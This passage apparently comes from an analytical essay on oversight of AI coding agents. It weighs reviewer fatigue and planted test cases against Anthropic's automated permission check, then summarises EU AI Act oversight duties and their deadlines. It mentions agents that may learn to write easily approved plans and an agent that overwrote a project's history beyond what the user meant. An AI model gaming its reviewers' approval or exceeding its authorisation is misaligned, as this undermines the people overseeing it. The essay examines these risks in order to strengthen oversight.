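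Mitchell and colleagues would use missed cases to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also list warning signs that are easier to collect, such as shorter reviews with no change in approvals, or a reviewer who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. These signs show that something has changed but not which error has become more common. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the same data can be used for workplace surveillance. People who know their employer scores them on planted cases may also learn to spot those and neglect the rest.

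### Who should do the checking

The main disagreement is over whether to improve the human reviewer's working conditions or to take most of the reviewing away from her.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. In their view, long use of automation wears down the attention and skill that oversight depends on. They want organisations to schedule breaks, have people regularly do the underlying work without AI, and drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Nobody should oversee an agent if they gain from approving its work. They add that developers may train future agents on users' approvals. A tired person approves plans that are easy to skim, so the next agent may learn to write such plans.

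This position paper draws on decades of research on automation, but it doesn't test its proposals, some of which are new, on people overseeing agents. It concedes that people may dislike systems that make them rely on AI less.

Anthropic compares its automated check with how people behave now. The check stopped far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 testers did, and customers report fewer interruptions. Vorwerck writes that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. These figures come from the company that makes the product, and it chose which customers to quote. However, Anthropic doesn't claim that auto mode is better for everyone. In March 2026, its engineers wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression".

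Some customers follow the company's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for most work but verifies each action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be.

Other proposals would slow the system down or stop it from acting alone. ARI wants at least five seconds before most lethal engagements, and the SARC framework would block an agent's action if no operator can respond in time. The EDPS asks organisations to give reviewers enough time and suggests that two people check critical decisions. A company could likewise limit coding agents to the number of requests its reviewers can read, such as 120 an hour for a reviewer who needs 30 seconds for each. This would slow the work considerably, and it wouldn't help if the reviewer approves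 everything anyway.

These positions overlap more than they appear to. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks for things that need no judgement, and Anthropic accepts human review for grave actions. They differ mainly about the cases in between and about what a well-supported person could achieve. Anthropic compared its check with people answering ordinary prompts, but not with people who had breaks, saw a dozen requests a day and had written down their limits beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues haven't shown that such people would do better than the check. A trial with both groups would be more informative than either side's present evidence.

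For routine commands, I find Anthropic's case stronger, because a person who clicks through hundreds of prompts adds little. But a person might still help with the kind of mistake the check makes. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, which didn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history. She knows what she meant, so asking her whether her request covered the overwrite is a better use of her attention than asking her to approve every command.

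One objection to keeping people only for the hard cases dates back to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves operators with the most difficult tasks while taking away the practice that would prepare them. A reviewer who sees 12 unusual requests a day may be rested but lack the practice to judge them well. Planted cases would give her some of that practice and also measure her errors.

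### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The safe state matters when an agent is interrupted partway through a task such as moving a database.

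As *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out, these duties add to the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Oversight is meant for the risks that remain, so a provider can't use it to excuse an unreliable system.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum decision window, no maximum number of escalations per hour and no acceptable rate of missed harm. It requires oversight measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider whose overseers have five seconds per decision could therefore comply if five seconds is enough to judge the case. The provider could show this by, for example, giving overseers planted test cases at different paces.

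Under the article, overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness alone may achieve little. A general warning that some statements were false did not weaken the illusory truth effect, and a reviewer who knows about over-reliance can still click "allow" without scrutiny after hundreds of requests.

The organisation that uses the system also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a serious risk. The text doesn't mention workload, but a company that gave a reviewer more requests than she could read would have trouble arguing that she had the necessary support.

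For one kind of system, remote biometric identification (such as face recognition in a public place), the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate, though a false match in those fields can do great harm.

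None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those in products covered by existing safety laws. An agent that tidies up an ordinary company's files would probably fall outside both groups.

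Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. If public authorities are meant to use them, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.
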